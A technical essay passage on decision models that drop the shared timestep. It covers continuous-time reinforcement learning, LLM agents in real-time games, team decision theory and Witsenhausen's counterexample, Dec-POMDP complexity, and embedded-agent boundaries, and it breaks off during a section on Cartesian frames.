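If the robot's estimates can each be wrong by 0.05, it still ranks the two actions correctly with steps of 0.1 seconds, but with steps of 0.01 seconds it may prefer to move away. A robot that moves away for a single step loses almost nothing, but one that does so every time never reaches the charger and loses the whole 5.905.

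The same thing happens whenever the state changes smoothly. Let V(s) be the value of state s under the policy, r(s, a) the reward per second, and F(s, a) the rate at which the state changes. For a short step,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δ + γ^δ V(s′), with s′ ≈ s + F(s, a) δ.

Over such a step V(s′) is close to V(s) + V′(s) F(s, a) δ, and γ^δ is close to 1 + δ ln γ. Multiplying out and dropping terms in δ² gives

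Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δ [r(s, a) + V′(s) F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ].

The action appears only inside the brackets, and δ multiplies everything there, so every action's Q approaches V(s) as δ shrinks to zero. A continuous-time model therefore still assigns a value to each state but not to "the next action", because continuous time has no next moment.

The last column of the table suggests dividing the difference between Q and V by δ. The result, called the rescaled advantage, approaches a useful number as δ shrinks instead of vanishing. Leemon Baird proposed this in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues adapted it to deep neural networks. In their tests, the adapted method was less sensitive to step length than standard methods on several simulated control tasks, though not clearly so on all of them. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) also builds on an advantage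 per unit of time.

The remedy has its own difficulties. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) reports that methods that learn directly from recorded single steps lose the signal about actions as the steps shrink, while methods that keep the signal have to learn two linked functions at once.

Randomness causes a further problem for algorithms that learn the distribution of returns as well as the average. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the average difference between actions shrinks in proportion to δ, but the distributions of returns can converge only as fast as √δ. At δ = 0.01, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. Dividing by δ would keep the average difference stable but make the random part grow without limit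 as δ shrinks, so these algorithms need a different scaling.

Short steps also weaken exploration. Suppose the robot usually heads for the charger, but at each step picks a random direction with probability 0.2. Its average speed towards the charger is 0.8 metres per second whatever the step length. With one-second steps, its position after a second typically varies by 0.6 metres around the average. With 0.01-second steps, the random choices nearly cancel and the variation is only 0.06 metres. Tallec and colleagues prove that as the step length approaches zero, such an agent's path becomes fixed, so it does not explore.

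A modeller also has to adjust the discount. If γ stays at 0.9 per step when the steps shrink from 1 second to 0.01, the charger is 500 steps away and its reward is worth about 10⁻²². *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a discrepancy between the discrete and continuous totals that remains even when the discount is carefully chosen. For example, a reward of 1 per second forever is worth 10 if discounted by 0.9 once a second, and 9.49 if discounted continuously.

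### Language models on a live clock

Large language models take seconds to answer, so whether the environment waits matters more for them than for small networks. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the same game tasks with the clock paused during each answer and with it running. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per answer, beat Jev, a decision model that took about half a second, in five of six games. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

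A model can answer quickly and still act on an outdated state. Pan and colleagues separate response latency, the time until the answer arrives, from action age, the time until it takes effect. In one run of *Snake*, the model chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it was given. The answer took 824 milliseconds, but the game advanced every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had already moved down one more square and the turn led it into a deadly object.

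In *ROAR*, a shooting game for several players, each agent and the environment run in separate threads. An agent reads the latest observation from a buffer and leaves its action in another, and the environment takes whatever it finds there at fixed intervals. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, report these scores on the level where four copies of the same model cooperate:

| Agent | Typical answer time | Environment waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
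|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based program | under 0.1 ms | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At the fastest setting, about 80 steps pass while Gemini produces one answer, and it performs worse than a much weaker model and far worse than a simple program. Gemini ran over the internet and Qwen on a local machine, so the comparison measures whole systems, not just the models.

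Agents that answer quickly can do poorly on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues compared a planning agent, which reasons for as long as it needs, with a reactive agent, which must answer within each step. As the time per step, measured in tokens, fell from 32,000 to 4,000, the planning agent's average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05. The reactive agent coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. A combined system, in which a quick model reads the unfinished reasoning of a slow one, fell only to 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and to 0.50 on the hardest games.

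Schneider and colleagues asked whether one model could learn to balance the two. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on *Frogger* and *Snake*. The version trained only in the waiting loop lost at least 97% of its reward on every task when the interval between updates shrank from 400 tokens to 50. They then added three changes to the training, one at a time:

| Score on *Snake* | 200 tokens per update | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
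|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the waiting loop | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| + training in the live loop | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| + new observations while the model reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| + a clock that speeds up during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

These scores are for task types the model had trained on. On an unfamiliar type, the same changes raised the score at 50 tokens from 0.01 to 0.60.

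The ways of failing explain the difference. On an unfamiliar *Frogger* task at 50 tokens per update, the episodes ended as follows:

| Agent | Failed by not acting | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the waiting loop | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with a fixed limit on reasoning | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained with all three changes | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent from the waiting loop made no wrong moves but never moved in time. A fixed limit on reasoning solved the timing problem but caused many bad moves. The full training left some errors of both kinds, but far fewer in total.

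Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games and measured time in tokens. Their training also requires the trainer to slow down the clock, which is impossible in the physical world. Pan and colleagues avoid slow reasoning during play by having GPT-6.1-sol analyze Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, which is still low.

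These tests give strong evidence against the assumption that the environment waits. But they all use a fixed tick, and the simulated world has one definite state at each tick, so they don't test whether a global state or a shared sequence of steps exists.

### A clock for each module

Robots often consist of modules that run at different speeds. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a camera delivers 30 images per second, a model that controls skills such as grasping runs twice a second, and a motor controller runs 200 times a second. A planner runs only when another module asks for a new plan. The three regular rates would fit a shared grid of 600 steps per second, with most modules idle at most steps. No grid fixed in advance would fit the planner, because its start times and computing times both vary.

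*Retriever* is a framework for programming such systems without a single global timestep. Each module has its own memory and its own clock, and exchanges streams of time-stamped values with the others. A module that runs at time t may use only values published before t, and the programmer specifies which of those it uses. Suppose a stream carries the values 1, 4, 9 and 16 at 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 seconds. A module that runs at 0.50 seconds and asks for the latest value gets 9. If it asks for the last 0.3 seconds, it gets 4 and 9.

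Zhao and colleagues prove that a rerun from the same starting memory gives the same outputs, however the computer schedules the work, if it uses the recorded inputs, random choices, and times at which each module ran and published its results. This makes faults repeatable. The theorem takes the timing as given and doesn't predict it, much as an interleaving takes the scheduler's choices as given.

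Letting modules overlap also helped a real robot slightly. When the planner could prepare the next plan while the robot was still carrying out the current skill, the robot completed 73% of a task that involved finding and using a spice, compared with 63% without this overlap. On a bag-fetching task, it completed 100% with the overlap and 93% without it.

*Retriever* drops the shared numbering and the rule that all parts update together, but it keeps a shared time axis. Each event's time is a real number, so any two events are either ordered or simultaneous, and the pattern formed by W, C₁ and R in Wentworth's example can't occur. Each stream has only finitely many events in any stretch of time, so a modeller could still merge the streams into one numbered list. That list is correct only if the modules' time stamps are comparable, which requires their clocks to agree. The system also has a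 global state at every instant, made up of the modules' memories, the values in the streams and the physical surroundings, although no module can read it.

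## Decisions made in different places on different information

If no part of a system can read the global state, each part has to decide using the information that has reached it. The standard account of rational choice describes a single agent who revises one set of beliefs after each observation and then takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it doesn't directly cover this situation.

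Wentworth's later post *Distributed Decisions* takes up the problem by comparing a person with a company. About every 100 milliseconds, observations flow into a person's brain, change its model of the world and lead to muscle movements. Wentworth thinks the state-update model fits a person only roughly and a company much worse. In a company, a cashier serves customers while a marketing editor rewrites an advertisement, and most of what each of them learns never reaches the other.

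### Why checking twice can be right

In the post's main example, some friends want to watch a film. One checks whether Netflix has it while another looks through a pile of their parents' DVDs. The second friend finds nothing and then checks Netflix, not knowing that the first already has. If one person had checked Netflix twice, we would assume they had forgotten the first result. Wentworth argues that the friends may have acted sensibly, because waiting for a message can take longer than a second check.

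Suppose that Ana and Ben each need 2 minutes to check a place, and that a message takes 10 minutes to arrive. The film is equally likely to be on Netflix, among the DVDs or in neither place. If it is in neither, one of them has to order it. Ordering costs money, so they do it only when one of them knows that both places have failed. The table shows how many minutes pass before somebody has found or ordered the film:

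| Plan | On Netflix | Among the DVDs | In neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana checks Netflix, Ben checks the DVDs, and both wait for messages | 2 | 2 | 12 | 5.3 |
| They start the same way, then each checks the other's place | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Ben checks both places and Ana does nothing | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |

The second plan is the fastest, even though it makes four checks of two places when the film is in neither. If a check took 10 minutes and a message took 2, waiting would be better, averaging 10.7 minutes against 13.3.

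One commenter objected that the friends had failed to coordinate and could have divided up a list of places. The objection is a good one when there are more places to search. If the film might also be on Amazon, Ben should check there before Netflix, which Ana is already covering. But dividing the list doesn't remove the need for repeated checks at the end, because somebody has to know that every search has failed before ordering.

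### Deriving the rule

Wentworth's rule is that each action should maximise expected utility given the information available to whoever takes it, including expectations about what the others will see and do.

The rule follows from the definition of expected utility. Let a world w be a complete description of everything the agents don't control, with probability P(w). One agent observes y(w), and its policy assigns an action a(y) to each possible observation. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the expected utility is

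E[u] = Σ_w P(w) u(w, a(y(w))).

Grouping the worlds by what the agent observes in them gives

E[u] = Σ_y P(y) Σ_w P(w | y) u(w, a(y)).

The action a(y) appears only in the term for the observation y, so the agent can choose the best action for each observation separately, ignoring worlds where it would have observed something else. The factor P(y) multiplies the whole term, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

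When Ana finds that Netflix doesn't have the film, she rules out the worlds in which it does, leaving "among the DVDs" and "in neither" with a probability of one half each. Ben has checked only the DVDs and not found it, so he is left with "on Netflix" and "in neither". No single set of beliefs describes them both, but each is working on some of the terms of the same sum over possible worlds.

The derivation assumes that an action taken after one observation has no effect in worlds where the agent observes something else. Wentworth mentions that some puzzles in decision theory violate this assumption, and he leaves them aside. The derivation also assumes that everyone else's policy stays fixed, which causes problems in much more ordinary cases.

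### Agents that each choose well and do badly together

Suppose two agents each choose left or right. Each scores 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. "Both left" satisfies Wentworth's rule because neither agent gains by switching alone, even though each would score twice as much if both chose right.

The rule also allows a third, worse solution, in which each agent chooses left with probability 2/3. Each then expects to earn 2/3 whether it chooses left (2/3 × 1) or right (1/3 × 2), so neither can do better by changing its policy.

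These agents need to choose their policies together. More information about the world wouldn't help them, since they already know everything relevant about it. The best joint policy must satisfy the rule, because otherwise changing one agent's action could improve it, but a policy can satisfy the rule without being the best.

Economists had studied this problem long before. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed starting a scientific theory of organisations with the team, a particularly simple kind. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) repeats Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 definition of a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. Team theorists look for the set of decision rules that is jointly best for all the members. They call a set of rules *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule,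 which is what Wentworth's rule requires.

### When the rule is enough

Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimal set of rules is also the best joint one. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits him with the first result of this kind. Expressed in terms of a cost that the team wants to keep low, the main conditions are:

- The team is *static*, which means that no member's action affects what another member observes.
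- The cost is convex in the members' actions. If the team takes the average of two joint choices, the cost is never higher than the average of the two costs.
- The cost is differentiable, so it has no kinks.

Radner also assumed local finiteness, a technical condition that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed. If the cost function is strictly convex, the best set of rules is unique.

The left-right game fails the second condition. If both agents choose right with the same probability s, their average payoff is (1 − s)² + 2s², or 1 − 2s + 3s². This falls from 1 to 2/3 as s rises from 0 to 1/3, then climbs to 2 as s rises to 1. Small changes from "both left" therefore lower the average payoff, even if the agents make them together.

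A kink can cause the same trouble. Suppose two people lift a table, and each raises one end to a height between 0 and 1. Their payoff is the height of the lower end minus a tenth of the sum of the two heights. When both ends are on the floor, the payoff is 0. It falls to −0.1 if one person lifts alone to height 1, and rises to 0.8 if both do. The negative of the payoff is convex, but it has a kink wherever the two heights are equal.

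Here is a case that meets all the conditions. Two branches of a firm share a warehouse. Branch 1 knows how far its own customers' demand is above or below normal, d₁, and branch 2 knows the same for its customers, d₂. The two numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The branches place extra orders a and b, which may be negative, and the firm's cost is

(a + b − d₁ − d₂)² + a² + b².

The first part penalises a mismatch between orders and demand, and the other two penalise large orders. If branch 2's order averages zero, branch 1 does best by minimising (a − d₁)² + a², so it orders half of d₁. Branch 2 likewise orders half of d₂. The expected cost is 1, compared with 2 if neither branch orders anything. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules does better, even one the branches work out together.

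If the branches could share their numbers, each would order a third of the total d₁ + d₂, and the expected cost would fall to 2/3. A phone call is worth making if it costs less than 1/3. Each branch needs only one number from the other, no matter how many customers' purchases are included in it.

Wentworth suggests that distant parts of a large system usually need only such small summaries of one another. If a station on a company's assembly line in Shenzhen spends 10 cents more per item, a cashier in New York needs to charge about 10 cents more but doesn't need to know why. He proposes that these summaries are what we call resources, such as money and stock. A commenter found this puzzling, because people use up resources, whereas the summaries in Wentworth's theory are supposed to persist over long distances. Wentworth replied that he shared most of the commenter's confusions.

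The warehouse rules are also linear, as each order is a fixed multiple of what the branch knows. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that linear rules are always among the best when the cost is quadratic and all the random quantities are Gaussian (normally distributed). Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that without such restrictions even static team problems are NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves them all. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) proves a version of Radner's result under wider conditions, in which the cost has to be convex only after averaging over what no member of the team observes.

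### Actions that carry information

Agents that act in the same world often affect what the others see. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) calls a team *dynamic* if at least one member's information depends on another's action. Radner's theorem does not cover such teams, and Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed how badly the simple methods can fail for them. His example has two controllers and three steps:

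1. Chance picks a number x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The first controller sees x₀ and adds a correction u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The correction costs k²u₁².
3. The second controller sees x₁ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. It guesses that x₁ is u₂, and the guess costs (x₁ − u₂)².

If the second controller knew what the first one had seen, the total cost could be zero. The first would leave x₀ alone and the second would give x₀ as its guess. Control theorists call this the classical information pattern, in which everything known at one step is still known at every later step. Under that pattern, problems with linear equations, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise always have an optimal rule that is affine, meaning a multiple of the observation plus a constant. Some researchers had conjectured that this was also true without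 the classical pattern.

Take σ = 5 and k = 0.2. The best affine rules for the first controller either keep about 96% of x₀ or cancel about 96% of it. Both lead to an expected cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen's alternative is for the first controller to move every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative one to −5. If x₀ is 3, for example, the correction is 2 and costs 0.16. The second controller then sees a number near 5 or near −5 and can almost always tell which of the two it is. The corrections cost

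2(1 − √(2/π)) ≈ 0.404

on average, and the second controller's mistakes add less than 0.0001.

Witsenhausen also proved that each controller's best affine rule is the best possible reply to the other's, even among rules that are not affine. The affine pair therefore satisfies Wentworth's rule, although its cost is more than twice that of the alternative. The better plan requires the first controller to use its action as a signal and the second to read it as one, and neither change is worth making without the other.

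The two-value plan is not optimal either. Witsenhausen improved on it by using more than two values. He proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but did not find one. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) turned the person-by-person conditions into two linked equations and solved them numerically. Their results confirmed that affine rules are best for some values of σ and k but not for others.

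Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined exactly when a linear rule is optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, a linear rule is optimal whatever the cost of corrections. For larger σ, it is optimal only if k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so k = 0.2 is far below it. Below the threshold, no optimal rule for the first controller has a simple formula, such as one made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Under an optimal rule, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ never settles on one value as x₀ grows. Lu and Li point out that this concerns only exact solutions, and that a simple rule might still come very close to the lowest cost.

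### The intrinsic model

In the counterexample, the order of moves matters only because it limits what each controller can know. In 1971 Witsenhausen proposed a general theory, which he called the intrinsic model, that starts from information. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) explains that a game tree starts with the order of moves and adds information to it, while in Witsenhausen's model "information comes first" and an order may or may not follow.

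Each agent in the model makes exactly one decision, so a person who decides ten times counts as ten agents. A *configuration* lists every agent's decision and the outcome of chance, or "Nature". An agent's *information field* determines which configurations the agent can tell apart. A strategy assigns a decision to every configuration, but must assign the same decision to any two that the agent can't tell apart. The model has no time variable, and neither do Cartesian frames, which tabulate an agent's options against those of its environment.

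Suppose Alice chooses top or bottom and Bob chooses left or right, which makes four configurations. If neither can tell any of the four apart, they act independently and the model doesn't specify an order, whereas a game tree would have to put one of them first arbitrarily. If Alice can tell left from right but Bob still can't tell any of the four apart, this difference in information means Bob has to go before Alice.

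Some combinations of information fields allow strategies that don't determine a single outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob can each see the other's decision. Alice's strategy is to choose top exactly when Bob chooses left, and Bob's is to choose left exactly when Alice chooses top. Two outcomes fit both strategies (top with left, and bottom with right), and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. If Bob instead chooses left exactly when Alice chooses bottom, no outcome fits. Witsenhausen called a model *solvable* if every combination of strategies has exactly one outcome for each choice by Nature.

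Even a solvable model may be impossible to carry out. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) illustrates one of Witsenhausen's examples with a story. Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed, and each reaches out a hand to the left or to the right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. Suppose each person reaches right after hearing a clap and left otherwise. The only consistent outcome is that all three reach left and nobody hears anything. For Alice to reach right, she must have heard Bob and Carol clap, which requires Bob to reach right and Carol to reach left. But Bob reaches right only if he hears Carol and Alice clap, which requires Carol to reach right.

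Every combination of strategies in this game has a single outcome, but the game can't start because all three people have to wait for each other. What each person hears depends on what the other two do.

Witsenhausen's causality condition rules out such cases. A model is *causal* if each configuration can be assigned an order of the agents so that each agent's information depends only on Nature and on the decisions of agents earlier in the order. Witsenhausen proved that every causal model is solvable.

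The order of decisions can differ between configurations. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a coin toss. After heads, Alice decides first and Bob sees her decision. After tails, Bob decides first and Alice sees his. This model is causal, but a graph with one node for each person's decision would need arrows in both directions, so it would not be a DAG. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) contrasts Witsenhausen's model, in which the information fields determine whether a causal order exists, with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the order is fixed.

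The database race has the same structure as the coin toss. Nature picks the order in which requests reach the database, and that order determines whether process 2's reading depends on process 1's write. The intrinsic model can therefore represent the race that Lang thought a causal model could not. The modeller still has to supply the probability of each order, as with a scheduler.

This question matters in practice to engineers designing systems that might deadlock. *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I* (1992) points out that the usual notion of causality assumes an order of all inputs and outputs fixed in advance, which many distributed systems lack. It uses Witsenhausen's model to study how a less restrictive notion of causality relates to freedom from deadlock.

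### When a clock reveals too much

A model may have a suitable order for every configuration and still be impossible to schedule. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015) demonstrate this in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* with a simple two-player game. A coin toss decides who goes first. Each player in turn then guesses whether she went first and earns 1 if she is right. Under the rules, a player can't tell whether she is first or second, so she should earn 1/2 on average whatever she does.

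Suppose the players have a clock and know the schedule. If the organiser tosses the coin at time 0, asks one player at time 1 and the other at time 2, both players know the answer and earn 1. Asking them at the same moment would solve this problem, but not in a version where the second player gets to guess only if the first was right.

No fixed schedule can hide from the players who goes first. Player 1 would have to be asked for her decision at one set time, whether she goes first or second, and so would player 2. But player 1's time has to be earlier than player 2's after heads and later after tails, so the two times can't both be fixed.

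Random times don't completely solve the problem. For a player to learn nothing about the order from the time of their turn, that time must have the same probability distribution whether they go first or second. But if turns are at least one unit apart, player 1's average time would have to be both at least one unit earlier and at least one unit later than player 2's, which is impossible.

The organiser can come close, however. She picks a whole number i from 1 to N − 1 at random, and asks the first player at time i and the second at time i + 1. A player asked at time 1 knows that she is first, and one asked at time N knows that she is second. A player asked at any other time learns nothing, because she is equally likely to be first or second. The probability that neither player learns anything is (N − 3)/(N − 1), or 98% for N = 101. A player's average earnings are then 0.505, slightly above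 the intended 0.5.

Jakobsen and colleagues also give a test for any game of this kind. It uses a graph with one node for each set of situations that a player can't tell apart, and an arrow from one node to another if a situation in the first can lead directly to a situation in the second. An exact schedule exists if and only if the arrows contain no loop. In the guessing game, the arrows form a loop from player 1 to player 2 and back.

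Every game has an approximate schedule, but some schedules must be very long. Let ε be the most a schedule may leak, measured by how much the distribution of times can differ between situations that should look the same. Some games need time of at least 2^(2^(…^(1/ε))), a tower of powers whose height grows with the number of players. With only two 2s and ε = 0.1, the tower is 2^(2^10), a number with 309 digits.

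A modeller can still number the steps of the guessing game, since every play of it is an ordinary sequence. But if the players can see this shared sequence of timesteps, it gives them information, and the model may describe a different game. Two programs without clocks could play the original game exactly if each acted only when a message arrived.

### Decentralised decision processes

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually model teams in a way that keeps all three assumptions of the state-update model. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, for m agents. The world has one state s. At each timestep all the agents act, and the world moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ). Each agent then receives its own observation, and the team receives one shared reward.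 An agent's policy assigns an action to each possible history of its own observations. With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that a team generally has no such summary. The best action for one agent depends on what the others are about to do, which depends on what they have observed. Even an agent that knew the exact state of the world would still have to predict the others' actions.

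Without a summary, the number of policies to compare becomes enormous. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and two possible observations, and each acts five times, always after a new observation. Each agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories, which allows 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, policies. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of policies.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that no efficient method solves every case of deciding whether a team can earn at least a given total reward within a limited number of steps. They also compare the difficulty of this problem with that of the single-agent version. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) adds results for easier special cases. A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations reveal the state.

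| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with three or more agents | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP whose agents don't affect each other's states or observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one shared goal state and uniform costs | P-complete |

Computers can solve problems in P in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. PSPACE problems need only moderate memory but may take exponential time. For problems in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time, and finding one probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Nobody has proved that POMDPs are harder than MDPs in this sense, but Dec-POMDPs are provably harder than MDPs because P and NEXP are known to differ.

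The proof for two agents uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover an n × n grid with square tiles of given types, where only certain types may lie next to each other and the top left tile has a fixed type. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile type for its square. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example because the squares are neighbours and those types may not lie next to each other.

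Neither agent knows which square the other has, so to be sure of never losing a point, they need answers that fit together for every possible pair, which requires a correct tiling of the whole grid. If they could see both squares, they would need only two tiles that suit those squares. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment picks the two squares in 40 timesteps, one binary digit at a time, while a complete policy has to cover more than a million squares.

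## Describing an agent without timesteps

Witsenhausen's intrinsic model shows that a theory of decisions doesn't need a time variable. But it begins with a list of the decisions and who makes them, so a modeller who has only a description of a physical system can't use it to find an agent in that system. Some proposals don't assume this list. To replace the state-update model, a proposal has to put events in some order and specify what the agent observes, does and wants.

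### Embedded agents that still run in steps

One motive for these proposals is that real agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Alexei sits outside the game, sees only pixels, sends only button presses, and can hold the whole game in his head. Hutter's AIXI is the formal version of Alexei. Unlike AIXI, an agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and has parts similar to those of its environment.

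None of these differences concerns timesteps. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the agent fully inside its environment and kept the update rule. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. An outside machine still runs that program. Orseau and Ring then removed this machine too, so that the environment computes the agent, and the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides. The agent at step t is now just a string of bits, πₜ, and the value of a history is

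V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1. Separate actions and observations have disappeared, but the numbered steps and the rule for the next one remain.

Their example is an agent in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern in the square is its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise, so a good starting square can avoid or survive whatever drifts in from outside. Suppose the utilities of successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A design whose heart lasts exactly three steps has an expected utility of 0.875. A design whose heart lasts one step with probability 1/2,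 and otherwise lasts forever, has an expected utility of 0.75. If the weights shrank slowly enough, the second design would rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on how much happens per step, as discounting did in an interleaving.

The model is much less clear about the agent than about time. The boundary of the original square soon becomes unclear, and πₜ comes to describe whatever part of the environment the utility function scores. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes, so it offers no way to compute ρ from observations. The best agent need not contain any representation of its utility function. Orseau and Ring add that only the programmers who pick π₁ make a real choice, and the programmers are part of the environment too.

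Demski and Garrabrant describe the same trouble with choice from the agent's side. An agent that knows it will take a ten-dollar bill gives probability 0 to taking the five-dollar bill instead. If it conditions on taking the five to work out what would follow, it has to divide 0 by 0. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) reports that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found that an agent which treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment can reason its way into putting off an important task forever.

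A modeller who gave up timesteps would still face these hard problems. Embedding alone does not refute the state-update model, because Wentworth's objection depends on parts that run in parallel.

### The agent as a region of a graph

Wentworth's replacement is a computation DAG, in which each node is a local computation and each arrow carries a result from one computation to another. The modeller marks off a region of the graph and calls it the agent. The proposal takes the order of events as given, because the arrows already fix it.

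Consider a greenhouse controller made of two units. Unit 1 reads the temperature and decides about heating, and unit 2 reads the soil's moisture and decides about watering. Unit 1 also tells unit 2 what it has decided. The arrows are:

- temperature → reading 1 → decision 1 → command 1 → later temperature
- moisture → reading 2 → decision 2 → command 2 → later moisture
- decision 1 → decision 2
- temperature → later temperature, and moisture → later moisture

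Reading 2 has no order relative to reading 1 or command 1, so the units need no common clock. The agent's boundary consists of the two readings and the two commands. Anyone who knows those four values learns nothing more about the decisions from the temperature or the moisture, so the four form a Markov blanket. The readings are the agent's observations and the commands are its actions. The graph does not include what the agent wants, but a modeller could add a utility that depends on the later temperature and moisture.

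Wentworth calls this kind of boundary "not-quite-right" but gives no reason. The greenhouse shows one way it can fail. Suppose the modeller puts the boundary at the heater instead of at command 1. Every path of arrows from decision 1 to the later temperature still passes through the heater. But when we know the heater is off, the decision and the power supply carry information about each other, even though they are on opposite sides of the boundary. This happens because the heater runs only if unit 1 has sent the command and the power is on. Suppose unit 1 chooses heating half the time and the power works 90% of the time. If the heater is off, the probability that unit 1 chose heating is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If we then learn that the power has failed, that probability rises to 50%.

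If the boundary contains an effect with causes on both sides, such as the heater, a Markov blanket must also include some of those causes. Adding the power supply to the boundary restores the independence, but the agent neither senses nor controls the power supply. Shared memory makes such cases common, because a database field that both the agent and the environment can write to is an effect of both. Lang's objection about shared reads and writes was partly about this problem.

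A graph also has many Markov blankets. In a chain of ten computations with the environment at both ends, 21 different pairs of nodes separate a middle stretch from everything outside it. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Gurkenglas illustrated the problem with a prediction market. One might want to measure how well the platform moves money into smarter hands, but it isn't clear where to draw a boundary around the smart accounts. Someone replied that an ordinary Markov blanket should work and that the only difficulty was choosing which one. Gurkenglas doubted that picking a single blanket would go well, and compared it to putting single best guesses into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Using single guesses makes the lack of signals from other civilisations look like a paradox.

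This doubt affects how a modeller diagnoses faults. Suppose the greenhouse thermometer reads three degrees too high. If the thermometer is part of the environment, the agent is responding properly to a misleading input, but if it is part of the agent, the agent is faulty. A modeller who is unsure could give each boundary a probability, but Wentworth's post doesn't say how to assign the probabilities or what to do with them.

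### Options instead of steps

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, take choice as basic. A Cartesian frame is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of acts open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and a · e is the world that results from act a in state e. A world can be a complete history, so the definition needs no steps. In one of their examples a driver picks a route, and a number for how much she likes the result stands for each world:

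| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

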